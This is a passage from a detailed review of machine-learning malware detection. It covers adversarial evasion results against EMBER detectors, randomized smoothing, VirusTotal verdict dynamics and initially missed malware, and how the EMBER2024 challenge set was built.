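| AMG | 53.8% (EMBER), 11.4% (MalConv) | 2.3% on average |
| MalwareTotal | 98.7% (EMBER) | 92.6% and 98.5% (two products) |

The developers used different malware and different products, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the generators. AMG's results do repeat a pattern from 2018. Its agent, which had trained against EMBER, rarely evaded commercial products, while random changes evaded them 11.7% of the time. Training an agent against one detector may not help it evade another, and may even make it less able to.

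### Košťál and Jureček's altered files

Košťál and Jureček then used five generators to build the largest collection described here. They started from public malware in two groups, one labeled with 17 families and the other with 14 types, such as trojan or spyware. They ran one generator twice, against EMBER and against EMBER2024. If several generators produced a version of the same file, the researchers generally kept the version that a detector trained on EMBER2018 scored lowest, though they preferred files that had not grown too much.

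| | Family-labeled | Type-labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Originals that the 2018 detector flagged | 18,750 (42.1%) | 25,204 (73.4%) |
| Flagged originals that evaded it after alteration | 18,441 (98.4%) | 23,239 (92.2%) |
| Altered files in the finished set | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Altered files that it missed | 41,037 (92.5%) | 31,413 (93.5%) |

The evasion rates of 98.4% and 92.2% are high partly because of how the researchers selected the files. They applied up to six attacks to each original and used the target detector to choose the best result. In the family-labeled set, the detector had also missed most of the originals before they were altered. Of the 41,037 altered files it missed, 18,441 were successful evasions, and the other 22,596, more than half, came from originals it had already missed. Another 3,001 files were detected only after alteration.

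Evading the 2018 detector did not help much against good commercial products. Košťál and Jureček submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which ran 70 engines at the time, and looked separately at ten products that had done well in a recent independent test. Most of the ten resisted the attacks, though a few were weaker, and some of the other engines missed many altered files. Generators aimed at EMBER generally did worse against commercial engines than generators aimed at other targets.

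The detector released with EMBER2024 was also much harder to evade. Košťál and Jureček describe the generators' success rate against it as relatively low but give no figure. The generator they aimed at EMBER2024 supplied 3,570 files to the family-labeled set and 1,592 to the type-labeled set. The researchers chose these files by their scores from the 2018 detector, so the counts don't show how many files evaded the EMBER2024 detector.

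Before any alteration, the EMBER2024 detector caught 97.6% of the family-labeled files, compared with 42.1% for the 2018 detector. Newer training data probably explain much of the difference, and the EMBER2024 detector may have trained on some of these public files. The 2018 detector's threshold was also uncertain, because Košťál and Jureček took it from the figures for EMBER2017, where it gave an FPR below 0.1%, and did not check it for the 2018 detector. The low recall is still a reason for caution about evasion rates in general, because a generator that evades the 2018 detector has evaded one that already misses much of this malware unaltered.

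Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked. They relied on the generators' design, though they acknowledged that faults in the software can break a file. One generator clearly malfunctioned, returning the same altered file for different originals in more than 2,400 cases and the original unchanged in about 500. The researchers removed these from the finished sets. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 77,943 files would run. If the failure rate were the same as in the small check of 2018, about 15,000 would not.

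Košťál and Jureček also trained new boosted trees on ordinary features from the same malware collection. The new trees missed 26.1% of the altered family-labeled files, compared with 92.5% for the 2018 detector. For the type-labeled files, the new trees missed 72.9% and the 2018 detector missed 93.5%. Košťál and Jureček think the new trees did so well on the family-labeled files because many of those files are alike, which made them easy to memorize. So a fixed set of altered files can become much easier to detect when researchers retrain the detector, even if they keep the same features and training algorithm.

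The last experiment measured the effect of training on altered files with the wrong label. Such mislabeling could easily happen in practice to altered files that get past every engine on VirusTotal. When mislabeled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data for the family-labeled set, the share of altered files that the detector missed rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the damage. Adding altered files with the correct label generally reduced evasion.

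### Randomized smoothing as a defense

Training on altered files protects mainly against changes similar to those in the training data. Randomized smoothing is supposed to guarantee that no small change to an input can reverse its classification. The defender classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The guarantee holds if the majority is large enough.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues applied this to the 2,381 features of the second EMBER format. They divided the features into groups of about 50. To make a disturbed copy, they set some groups to zero and added random noise to some of the remaining features. They trained boosted trees on the originals and such copies, and classified each test file by a vote over 50 copies.

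From the share of copies that agree, they calculate a cautious lower estimate p of the probability that a disturbed copy gets the majority verdict. The verdict should then hold for any change to the feature vector smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. In their example, 90 of 100 copies agree, p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives an R of about 0.23.

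This guarantee has two problems. R is a distance between feature vectors, and one simple change to a file can move many features a long way. The formula also comes from work on images, and its proof requires noise on every number in the input. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features and erase others, so it is unclear whether the proof covers their method.

Giri and colleagues tested the defense on malware altered by a metamorphic engine, a program that rewrites machine code into equivalent instructions. The ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the altered files and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The ordinary detector had caught 99.77% of unaltered malware, so the alterations did not lower its detection rate. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that such changes significantly degrade ordinary detectors.

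A gap appeared only when they also disturbed the feature vectors directly. With 10% of the feature groups affected, the ordinary detector's recall fell to 94.77%, while the smoothed detector's stayed at 99.86%. At 40%, the figures were 84.14% and 99.60%. But these disturbed vectors may not correspond to any program that could exist, and the smoothed detector had trained on the same kind of disturbance. The experiment shows that the smoothed detector resists random noise, but it leaves open how well smoothing would handle altered files that do fool the ordinary detector.

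### Obfuscated files, red-team malware and field samples

Generators alter finished malware files, so the resulting files belong to the same families and are no newer than the malware they came from. This leaves out new families, which caused the most trouble for detectors in BODMAS. When Endgame announced the 2019 competition, it also acknowledged that real attackers more often change the source code or how they compile it than alter the finished file.

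The ERMDS dataset covers part of this gap with about 107,000 files from 2022, including malware obfuscated in its source code, in the finished program or by packing. Obfuscation makes a program harder to analyze without changing what it does. Unlike the generators' output, these files were not produced by searching for whatever would fool one particular detector.

*Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* compares ERMDS with two other sources of difficult malware. INFERNO has 1,432 malicious files made with the tools of red teams, security staff who imitate attackers, or with custom software for controlling infected computers. TRITIUM has 19,712 malicious files that turned up in real operations in 2022. Vieira, Vitorino and their co-authors trained detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, then trained a second group with ERMDS added. These are the shares of malware that their main detector,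 a pair of LightGBM models, caught at an FPR of 1%:

| Test files | Trained on EMBER and BODMAS | ERMDS added |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training datasets | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS | 9.4% | not tested separately |

The detector handled the field samples almost as well as its own test files, but it barely distinguished malicious files from benign ones on ERMDS, with a ROC AUC of 0.55. The reported F1 on ERMDS was 83.7%, which is impossible with that ROC AUC and the 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files the paper lists. If the paper swapped the two counts, a detector that flagged every file would have an F1 of about 83.5%, close to the reported score.

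Adding ERMDS to the training data made little difference on TRITIUM and INFERNO, but on SOREL-20M the detection rate fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to obfuscated files making each class more varied, which leaves less space between malicious and benign files. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) describes this as a trade-off: training on obfuscated files improves detection of such files and weakens it elsewhere. The table clearly shows the loss in detection, but the paper reports only a combined score for the held-out files, so it does not measure the improvement separately.

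It is also unclear why SOREL-20M was so hard to begin with. Age is an unlikely explanation, because its files date from 2017 to 2019, close to EMBER's, while TRITIUM's are several years newer and caused little difficulty. Differences in how the files were collected or processed seem more plausible.

The results on INFERNO are less certain at stricter thresholds because it has only 1,432 benign files. An FPR of 0.1% allows about one false alarm. At that rate, adding ERMDS appeared to cut detection from 81.9% to 45.2%, but a single unusual benign file could cause a drop of that size.

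Even so, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught most of INFERNO, which was designed to imitate evasive malware, and missed most of ERMDS. Designing malware to evade detection doesn't reliably make it hard to detect. None of these three datasets was built by selecting malware that antivirus products missed when it first appeared.

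## From 2019: studies of what antivirus products miss at first

Researchers can identify initially missed malware only in hindsight, after engines that missed a file on its first day start to flag it. Abrams (2017), in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, gives an example of how fast this can happen. On June 5, 2017, only three of the 39 scanners on Metadefender, a service similar to VirusTotal, detected one malicious file. On June 9, 34 of the 61 engines on VirusTotal detected it. The two services run different scanners, but that is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Abrams concludes that very few products could detect the file before June 9.

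### How engines catch up

The process often starts when someone submits a file to VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, the service forwards malware to the antivirus companies that failed to detect it. An analyst or an automated system at the company can then examine the file and write a signature. The simplest signature is the file's hash, which matches only that file. Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) believe that most engines on VirusTotal rely on lists of known malicious signatures (*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*).

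A company may also retrain its model on newer files, and the new model may catch malware that nobody there has looked at. Malware analysts publish reports that list the hashes of the files they studied, and any company can add those hashes to its list. Or a company can check other engines' verdicts and adopt them.

In a large experiment published with their survey of labeling methods, Zhu and colleagues tried to find out why verdicts change. They recorded 2.57 million changes, which they call flips. In 67% of flips, the engine had a newer update date than the day before. Its version number was usually the same, so the company had probably changed the signatures or model rather than the program itself. In another 15%, an engine gave different verdicts even though its version and update date were the same, which the researchers could not explain. About 3% occurred because VirusTotal was running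 older and newer copies of an engine at the same time, and the remaining 15% lacked the data needed to identify a cause. The 67% may overstate the effect of updates, because VirusTotal updates its engines daily and many flips would coincide with an update by chance.

### A year of daily verdicts

For this experiment, Zhu and colleagues chose 14,423 Windows programs first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018. At least one engine flagged 7,197 of them that day, and none flagged the other 7,226. The researchers then had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and followed the verdicts of 65 engines.

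About 81% of the files with no detections on the first day had at least one on a later day. Most of these detections meant little. More than two thirds of all verdict flips were part of brief glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and reversed it the next day.

The results are very different if a file counts as malicious only when at least two engines detect it. Only 442 of the 14,423 files were then malicious on some days and benign on others, and 6,975 never had two detections on the same day. Since 7,226 files started with no detections, between 251 and 442 of them (3.5% to 6%) must have reached two at some point. A single late detection is therefore poor evidence that the other engines had missed something, and the studies that count initially missed malware use a threshold of four or five detections.

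Individual engines' verdicts changed most often in the first week but kept changing all year. Only 9% of files kept the same verdict from every engine from day 50 onward, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that four weeks was long enough for verdicts to settle. The number of engines detecting each file was much steadier. For any threshold from 2 to 31 engines, fewer than 10% of files crossed it during the year.

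Of the 115 papers in the survey, 104 used a single scan of each file, which cannot show these changes. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) uses 25.1 million VirusTotal reports, also one per file, and warns that verdicts on files that were new at the time had probably not settled. It cites an earlier study of 734,000 programs from 2012 to 2014, in which companies changed their verdicts to correct errors, especially misses.

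Zhu and colleagues did not know which of their 14,423 files were really malicious. To check the engines' accuracy, they obfuscated four known ransomware programs to make 120 new files, and confirmed by hand that each one still worked. After about three months of daily VirusTotal scans, 75% of engines detected nearly all of the 60 files made with one obfuscation tool, but only 25% detected nearly all of the 60 made with the other.

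Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the same question on a far larger scale in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*. Their main dataset covers Windows programs from a single day.

### How often every engine misses a file

Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) give the best figures in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*. They collected the feed of all scan reports that VirusTotal sells, from December 2020 to December 2021. The reports cover 235 million files, 209.6 million of them new to VirusTotal. They looked for new files that had no detections on the first scan and at least four in the last report collected.

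They found 637,000 such files. They left out about 37,000 that went from zero to four or more detections within five minutes. The remaining 600,000 make up 0.3% of the new files.

That is a share of all new files in the data, including benign ones, but the share of malware can't be much higher. For the first 11 months the researchers stored only reports with at least one detection, so benign files are a minority. Based on a rough calculation from their other figures, the rate is a little under 0.4% of malware.

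Engines at first missed an average of 0.59% for families with at least 10,000 files, but they missed 9.5% of PCAcceleratePro, an unwanted Windows program, and 9.3% of Sagent, a family of Office macros that download other malware. They also missed 4.1% of Asacub, which steals information from Android phones. PDF documents made up 11% of the initially missed files but less than 5% of all files.

The true rate is probably higher, because a missed file counts only if VirusTotal scans it again. Van Liebergen and colleagues had just one report for 82% of files. If missed files were no more likely than others to be scanned again, the true rate would be about five times as high, or close to 2% of malware. But people may well resubmit files that look suspicious, which would make the correction smaller.

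Another of their results points to a similar order of magnitude. They grouped files by a structural hash, which tends to be the same for closely related programs, and found 190,000 undetected files in groups where several engines had flagged most of the members. These must all date from the last month, the only one in which the researchers stored reports without detections. The feed had 14.8 million files with at least four detections that month, so the 190,000 amount to about 1.3% of the detected malware. Some of them may be harmless, though, because resembling malware doesn't prove that a file is malicious.

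All these rates describe files that people send to VirusTotal, which are an unrepresentative sample of the world's malware. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's feed with records from tens of millions of Windows computers that run one company's antivirus product. Only 1.2% of the feed's files with four or more detections had appeared on those computers. The company had also detected 11.9 million malicious files that were not in the feed. The researchers looked up a random million of these, and 89% had never been submitted to VirusTotal. The ten most common families on customers' computers were all unwanted programs, such as bundled installers, while worms and viruses dominated the feed. A miss rate measured on the feed could therefore differ greatly from the rate that customers experience.

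The newer EMBER2024 can't update these figures because Joyce and colleagues collected the initially missed files separately from the rest of the dataset. Dividing the 6,315 initially missed files by the number of malicious files in EMBER2024 would therefore not give a miss rate.

### How long detection takes

Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, criticize antivirus evaluations that only compare detection rates. They say other factors also matter, including response time and detection regression, in which a product stops detecting malware it once detected. The glitches in the daily verdicts include many short regressions.

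For the 600,000 initially missed files, the median time from first submission to a report with at least four detections was 7 days. The mean was 23.8 days, so some files took much longer. Another 12% took less than a day. These figures depend on when someone asked for another scan. If four engines detected a file on day 2 but VirusTotal did not scan it again until day 9, the recorded delay would be 9 days.

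Counting time from a file's first submission to VirusTotal causes an error in the other direction, because a file with no detections that day may already have been in use for some time. Of the new files that van Liebergen and colleagues could find in both sources, 61% had reached a customer's computer before VirusTotal. The median lag was only 4.4 hours, but 12% of the files reached VirusTotal at least three months late. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) treat VirusTotal's first-seen date as the latest date by which a file must have existed. They cite older evidence that an antivirus company may see a file 100 days before VirusTotal does, and say they know of files that existed for months or years without reaching any such service.

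The time until a few engines detect a file also differs from the time until most do. Haq and colleagues took 1,500 recent files from MalwareBazaar, where security researchers share malware, and retrieved their VirusTotal results every day for 90 days. On average, 64% of engines detected a file at the start and almost 69% after 30 days, and the average hardly changed after that. The measurements began 4 to 11 days after the files were submitted to MalwareBazaar, so the fastest improvement may have come earlier. Waiting made little difference for some malware families, such as Valyria, whose older results were no better than recent ones in a larger set of 635,000 files.

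### Engines that move together

If engines made their mistakes independently, they would almost never all miss the same malware. If each of 70 engines had a 64% chance of detecting a file, the starting average in Haq and colleagues' test, the chance that all 70 would miss it would be 0.36⁷⁰, or about one in 10³¹. Even if each engine's chance were only 20%, they would all miss about one file in six million. The observed rate is at least one in a few hundred. Much of the difference must come from files that are hard for every engine, either because the malware is new or because its contents reveal little, but some of it comes from engines that are not really separate.

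Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' verdict histories and found five groups, with 16 engines in total, whose members had nearly identical histories. Some groups are easy to explain, since ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine and Avast and AVG merged in 2016. The largest group had six engines, including Bitdefender, ESET and G Data, and any two of them had almost the same history for about 98% of files. Microsoft and McAfee, which are unrelated companies, were in a group where the figure was 97%. Figures this high require agreement on most of the flagged files, not just on the many files that hardly any engine ever flagged, where agreement is easy. When one of these engines misses a file, the others in its group usually miss it too.

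To look for engines that follow others, the researchers counted how often engine B made the same flip as engine A within seven days after A did. They divided that count by A's total number of flips to score A's influence on B. Four engines, AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit, appeared to follow many others, and no engine influenced all the rest.

This is weak evidence of copying. AegisLab and F-Secure also had the most flips, and an engine that constantly changes its verdicts will often change one shortly after another engine does, even without copying it. The score doesn't correct for this. Two companies may also receive the same file from VirusTotal and reach the same conclusion a few days apart.

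Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, set up 36 imitation phishing sites, half of them copies of the PayPal login page and half of the US tax agency's. They submitted the addresses to VirusTotal, which passed them to 68 companies' scanners. Only 15 companies detected any of the sites in the first two weeks. Three of them flagged the same 26 sites, and another three flagged the same 15. All the PayPal copies had identical content, so it is hard to see why three independent scanners would miss the same ones.

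No company detected the tax agency copies during the first week. In the second week, the researchers submitted each site directly to one company's scanner. Some companies then began to flag these sites, and the sites received more visits. Peng and colleagues suspect that after one company flags a site, it shares the address with others, which then examine the site more closely. They didn't test this directly, and companies may handle files differently from web addresses. But such sharing would explain how a threat can go from no detections to many within days.

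### VirusTotal engines and installed products

The engines on VirusTotal differ from the installed products partly because they are command-line versions, which scan a file and report a verdict. An installed product can also watch what a program does after it starts, and may include a firewall that limits the damage. Stevens (2008) described an early example in which McAfee's business product inspected each script just before Windows ran it, when the script was easier to recognize. The command-line version lacked this feature and would probably miss a heavily obfuscated script.

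Many installed products also use cloud lookups. The product sends a file's hash to the company's server, which replies with what the company knows about that file. The server may have information that the signatures on the computer don't yet include, such as how many other customers have the file.

Abrams explains that antivirus companies sometimes detect a file on their customers' computers but deliberately don't show this on VirusTotal, because malware writers use the site to check whether antivirus products can detect their work.

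Conversely, an engine on VirusTotal may flag files that the installed product lets through. VirusTotal writes that companies very often adjust their engines for the service, with stronger heuristics, cloud access or signatures still in testing.

Two direct comparisons disagree about whether antivirus products detect more malware on VirusTotal or when installed on a computer. Zhu and colleagues installed 36 products on virtual machines and had them scan the 120 obfuscated ransomware files and 236 benign ones. For 25 of the products, the VirusTotal engine detected more of the malware than the installed version did, but for 26, the installed version had higher precision. *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (2022) instead reports that VirusTotal engines generally detect less malware than installed products, mainly because they don't use cloud-based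 detection.

The internet connection may explain part of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues disconnected their virtual machines for the main test, which turned off all cloud lookups. When they repeated it online, 13 of the 36 products gave different results and nine caught more malware. The gap narrowed, but VirusTotal engines still detected more. Their ransomware was also unusual, since all of it was obfuscated and came from only four programs. The products only scanned the files, so the comparison did not measure how well they would stop the ransomware once it started encrypting.

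Peng and colleagues found differences in their website test as well. For eight companies, the company's own scanner flagged a phishing page that VirusTotal reported as clean under that company's name. Part of the problem was that VirusTotal showed the results of one scan only after someone requested another, so a page could look clean there for days after a scanner had flagged it. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for that delay. They think VirusTotal may run reduced versions of some scanners.

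The number of engines that detect a file is also a poor guide to how many people are protected. Abrams cites April 2017 figures showing that the ten most popular products had 84% of the Windows antivirus market. If those ten detect a file and 50 others miss it, most users are protected.

None of these comparisons used files that every VirusTotal engine had missed, but they help to show which differences would matter for such files. If an engine misses a file even with the stronger heuristics used on VirusTotal, an ordinary scan by the installed product would probably miss it too, but cloud lookups, behavior monitoring and hidden detections could still stop it. So the 0.3% of new files that all engines missed at first probably includes some that installed products would have blocked on the first day, but nobody in these studies ran the files on protected computers to find out how many.

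## 2025: how the EMBER2024 challenge set was built

A VirusTotal report gives the engines' verdicts from the latest scan. A researcher who looks up an old piece of malware can see how many engines detect it now, but not whether any detected it on its first day. To collect malware that the engines first missed, researchers therefore have to save the first report and check again later. Joyce and colleagues did this for every file they considered for EMBER2024. The dataset's 3.2 million ordinary files and the 6,315 files in the challenge set all came from this procedure.

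### One file's path through the pipeline

Joyce and colleagues collected files for EMBER2024 from September 24, 2023 to December 14, 2024. Suppose that on March 5, 2024, someone submits a 32-bit Windows program that is new to VirusTotal. Following their actual procedure, the researchers retrieve VirusTotal's report within 24 hours, and none of the roughly 70 engines has flagged the program.

Joyce and colleagues made sure VirusTotal rescanned every apparently benign file at least 30 days after its first submission, and they requested the scan themselves if nobody else had. Van Liebergen and colleagues had to rely on other people to request second scans, and most of their files never got one.

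Say the second scan takes place on April 20, and nine engines now detect the program. On June 3, 90 days after the first submission, Joyce and colleagues query VirusTotal again and get the April results. They label each file by its most recent scan:

- A file is malicious if at least five unrelated engines detect it.
- A file is benign if no engine detects it.
- They discard any other file.

Three of the nine engines in the example use technology from the same company. Counting those three as one leaves seven unrelated detections, so the program is malicious. Because it had no detections in its first report, it goes into the challenge set.

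A single detection on March 5, even a chance detection by an engine that flags too many files, would have kept the program out of the challenge set and made it a candidate for the training set. Joyce and colleagues would have discarded the program if it had only four unrelated detections in April, and labeled it benign if it still had none. So the challenge set leaves out the malware that stayed undetected longest, and some of that malware may be among the training files labeled benign. There are probably few such files, since half of the initially missed files that van Liebergen and colleagues studied had four detections within a week, but their figures also cover only files that engines eventually detected.

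### Which engines count as unrelated

The rule of five unrelated engines builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *MalDICT*, Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023) labeled millions of malicious files with tags such as "ransomware" or "worm", using the names that engines gave them. They noticed that some products formatted their threat names in nearly the same way, and used public information to confirm which were connected. Most connections came from shared ownership or engine licensing. Eleven products used BitDefender's engine to some extent, often alongside their own technology, so a single mistake by that engine could produce eleven detections. The researchers therefore counted connected products as one vote when they agreed on a tag.

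They also used the malware in SOREL-20M to test how many votes a tag should need. With one vote, 66% of the tags were correct, and the method found 63% of the tags it should have. With five votes, 97% were correct, but it found only 25%. These figures are for tags, and deciding whether a file is malicious or benign may be easier. Still, they suggest that a threshold of five gives reliable labels but excludes many files, which the researchers acknowledged could bias the selection. The challenge set therefore lacks malware that only a few engines detected in the later scan, which may include some of the hardest cases.

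"Unrelated" companies here are those with no publicly known connection. Their engines can still agree almost all the time, as Zhu and colleagues found for Microsoft and McAfee.

### Weekly quotas and six file formats

Joyce and colleagues sorted each week's labeled files by format and label, then drew files at random from each group until they reached a quota. They skipped files larger than 100 MB and near-duplicates of files they had already chosen that week. The quotas depended on how many files were available, and Linux programs were the scarcest. Each week contributed 50,500 files, half malicious and half benign. The first 52 weeks, up to September 21, 2024, form the training set of 2,626,000 files. The last 12 weeks form the ordinary test set of 606,000 files.

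| Format | Files per week | Training set | Ordinary test set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows programs (Win32) | 30,000 | 1,560,000 | 360,000 | 3,225 |
| 64-bit Windows programs (Win64) | 10,000 | 520,000 | 120,000 | 814 |
| Programs for Microsoft's .NET platform | 5,000 | 260,000 | 60,000 | 805 |
| Android apps (APK) | 4,000 | 208,000 | 48,000 | 256 |
| PDF documents | 1,000 | 52,000 | 12,000 | 805 |
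| Linux programs (ELF) | 500 | 26,000 | 6,000 | 386 |

The first three formats are all kinds of PE file, so together they make up the Windows part of the dataset.

The challenge set has no quotas, because Joyce and colleagues wanted as many files as they could get, so its mix of formats is quite different from the ordinary test set's. PDF documents make up almost 13% of the challenge set but 2% of the ordinary test set, and Linux programs make up 6% instead of 1%. Android apps are less common in the challenge set, at 4% instead of 8%. A single score for the whole challenge set therefore gives PDFs and Linux programs about six times as much weight as the same score on the ordinary test set. Van Liebergen and colleagues had also found that PDFs were overrepresented among initially missed files. But the table doesn't show how often engines miss each format, since the quotas limited the number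 of ordinary files and not the number of challenge files.

Joyce and colleagues set no quotas for malware families either. The Berbew family alone has 174,481 files in EMBER2024, about 11% of the malicious total. The 12 largest families account for 34% of the malware in the training and test sets, while 3,124 of the 6,787 families have five files or fewer. A detector can do well on much of the ordinary test set by recognizing a few common families.

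The challenge-set column adds up to 6,291 files, 24 fewer than the 6,315 that Joyce and colleagues report. The missing 24 are Windows programs. The table lists 4,844 Windows challenge files, but Raff and Kapoor, who used the Windows part of the dataset to study file dates, counted 4,868. They also counted 1,444,868 malicious Windows files in total, which is exactly 4,868 more than the 1,440,000 in the training and test sets. The published size of the whole dataset, 3,238,315 files, also includes 6,315 challenge files.

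It is less clear which of the three Windows rows is wrong. The table has 805 for both .NET programs and PDFs, so someone may have copied the PDF number into the .NET row. In that case, the correct .NET number would be 829. The original table also had the wrong total for PDFs, 12,805. CrowdStrike gives 64,805 in its blog post.

### How near-duplicates were removed

Malware writers often release many slightly different copies of the same program. An ordinary hash can't identify these copies as similar, because changing one byte produces a completely different hash. Joyce and colleagues instead used the similarity hash from *TLSH* (Oliver, Cheng and Chen, 2013), which is designed to give similar files similar hashes.

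To compute a TLSH hash, a program moves a five-byte window along the file. At each position, it takes six three-byte combinations from the window and uses a fixed formula to choose which counter each one increases. The hash records which quarter of the totals each of 128 counters falls in, along with the file's approximate length and a few other values. The distance between two files is the sum of the differences between their hashes. A counter adds 1 to the distance if its totals in the two files are one quarter apart, 2 if they are two quarters apart, and 6 if they are three quarters apart. A distance of 0 means that the files are identical or nearly so, and unrelated files are often hundreds apart.

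Joyce and colleagues rejected a file if its distance from any file already chosen that week was 30 or less. They cited Oliver and colleagues' finding that only 0.00181% of unrelated pairs were that close, so the rule should rarely reject a file by mistake. But only 32.2% of related pairs were that close. A threshold of 100 caught 94.5% of related pairs, but also 6.43% of unrelated ones.

These percentages are at best a rough guide to results on malware. The test had 55,822 unrelated pairs, so 0.00181% is a single pair. Most of the 8,766 related pairs consisted of edited versions of text files. The malware in the related group was 20 files from each of three families, which can form only 570 pairs.

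Larson and Leach (2026) reported TLSH distances between real malicious programs in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, a study of datasets in which researchers turn each program's bytes into a picture. In MOTIF, a collection of 3,095 malicious programs, pairs that produced nearly the same picture had a median distance of 4 or less. The median was 280 for other pairs from the same family and 390 for pairs from different families. A threshold of 30 therefore removes near-copies but leaves most of a family in place, which helps explain why so many Berbew files remain in EMBER2024.

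Near-duplicates can also remain because Joyce and colleagues compared files only within the same week. Ordinary test files come from later weeks than training files, so this procedure never compared the two groups. For each challenge file, the researchers made sure the training and test sets contained no near-duplicates from the same week. But a near-copy of the invented program submitted on March 12, a week after the original, could be in the training set. Engines may have started to recognize the program by then, so the copy would probably be labeled "malicious", and a detector trained on it would easily detect the original. Joyce and colleagues also describe no check for near-duplicates within the challenge set, so a few malware writers who released many copies could account for a large part of it.

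Larson and Leach's results suggest that the effect of such duplicates varies a lot. In one Android dataset, 14.9% of the test pictures were identical to a training picture, and accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points when they removed duplicates and near-duplicates. On MOTIF, removing near-duplicates lowered the picture-based classifiers' scores by 10.5 points but did not lower the scores of classifiers that used feature vectors. Only 2.2% of the feature vectors had a near-duplicate, compared with 19.7% of the pictures.

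EMBER2024's detectors also use feature vectors, so this is somewhat reassuring. However, MOTIF is far smaller, and its classifiers had to name the malware's family, not separate malware from benign files. EMBER2024 includes each file's TLSH hash, so researchers can measure the extent of the problem there by searching the training set for close matches to each challenge file, whatever week the matches come from.

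### Why the challenge files come from all 64 weeks

Malware that antivirus products miss at first is rare, and Joyce and colleagues found only about 99 usable files a week. They therefore drew challenge files from the whole collection period, including the 52 weeks that supplied the training set. The 12 test weeks alone would probably have supplied around 50 Android apps and fewer than 100 Linux programs, too few to measure a detector's performance on those formats precisely.

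However, most of the challenge set is no newer than the training data. Of the 4,868 Windows files that Raff and Kapoor counted, only 605, or 12%, first appeared on VirusTotal after the newest training file. They did not count the other formats, but if the share is the same there, about 785 of the 6,315 challenge files are newer than the training data.

For the rest, a detector trained on EMBER2024 can learn from files that appeared after the ones it is tested on. The invented program appeared in March 2024, but the training set continues until September, so it may include later relatives of the program that engines could detect by then. The engines that missed the program in March had no such examples. Training on later files also breaks the first rule of *TESSERACT*, that every training file must be older than every test file. If a detector catches the program, we don't know whether it would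 have caught it on March 5. A miss is more informative, because the detector failed even with training files that weren't available to the engines in March.

The detector is also at a disadvantage because Joyce and colleagues kept the challenge files out of the training set, which should therefore contain little or no malware that every engine missed at first. The detector has to learn to recognize malware almost entirely from files that at least one engine flagged within a day. An antivirus company training its own model would have no reason to leave out malware that every engine missed at first.

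The Windows challenge files also become less frequent over time, falling from about 82 a week during the training period to about 50 a week afterwards. An even spread over the 64 weeks would put about 913 files in the last 12, rather than about 600. Joyce and colleagues made their second query "90 or more days" after submission, so the drop may have occurred because engines had more time to detect the older files. The malware itself may also have changed. Nobody has tested either explanation.

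### What the files' dates reveal

A file that VirusTotal first saw in October 2024 may have existed for months before that. Windows programs contain another date, the compile timestamp, which is supposed to record when the program was built. Raff and Kapoor found 266 Windows challenge files for which both dates were later than the training data. These files are the most likely to be really new. But a malware writer can put any date in the timestamp, and some ordinary development tools write meaningless ones.

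Raff and Kapoor called a timestamp obviously bad if, for example, it was zero, was more than a day later than the file's first submission, or appeared in at least 1,000 files. In the ordinary test set, 48% of malicious Windows files and 33% of benign ones had obviously bad timestamps. In the challenge set, the rate was 36%, closer to that of the benign files.

The gap between compile timestamp and first submission follows a similar pattern. For Windows malware in the whole dataset, the median timestamp was 3,157 days (more than eight years) before first submission, compared with about 204 days for benign files. Among the 605 later challenge files, the median gap, in either direction, was 127 days. These files more often have a recent, believable timestamp than ordinary malware does, much of which has one that looks wrong or very old. The timestamp is part of the feature vector, so a detector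 may have learned to associate old dates with malware.

### Version 3 of the feature vector

EMBER2024's feature format represents each file as 2,568 numbers. It replaced a format that depended on an old version of LIEF, a library for reading PE files, which in turn needed a version of Python that is no longer supported. CrowdStrike staff rewrote the feature code to use another library, pefile.

Version 3 also searches a file's text for 76 patterns, while older versions searched for a few, such as web addresses and file paths. It adds measurements from the PE headers, including the Rich header, an undocumented record of how Microsoft's development tools built the program. For signed programs, it includes the number of certificates, whether the developer signed the program without an outside authority, and the time between compiling and signing. It also has 88 features that record parsing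 problems, because packed or altered malware often breaks the rules of the PE format.

Of these additions, only the text search works on Android, Linux and PDF files. The vectors for these files have just 696 useful numbers, which describe the file's size, its first four bytes, how often different byte values occur, how random the bytes look, and what text the file contains. They don't directly describe, say, the permissions that an Android app requests. PE files that pefile can't read are limited to the same features.

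### What researchers can download

The dataset's record for each file lists its hashes, format, features, dates of first submission and latest scan, and the share of engines that detected it. Records for malware may also include a family name and tags for traits such as behavior or packing. Joyce and colleagues also released 14 trained LightGBM models. The records take up about 48 GB, but the challenge set is only 126 MB, so researchers can easily use it to test any existing detector that uses EMBER features.

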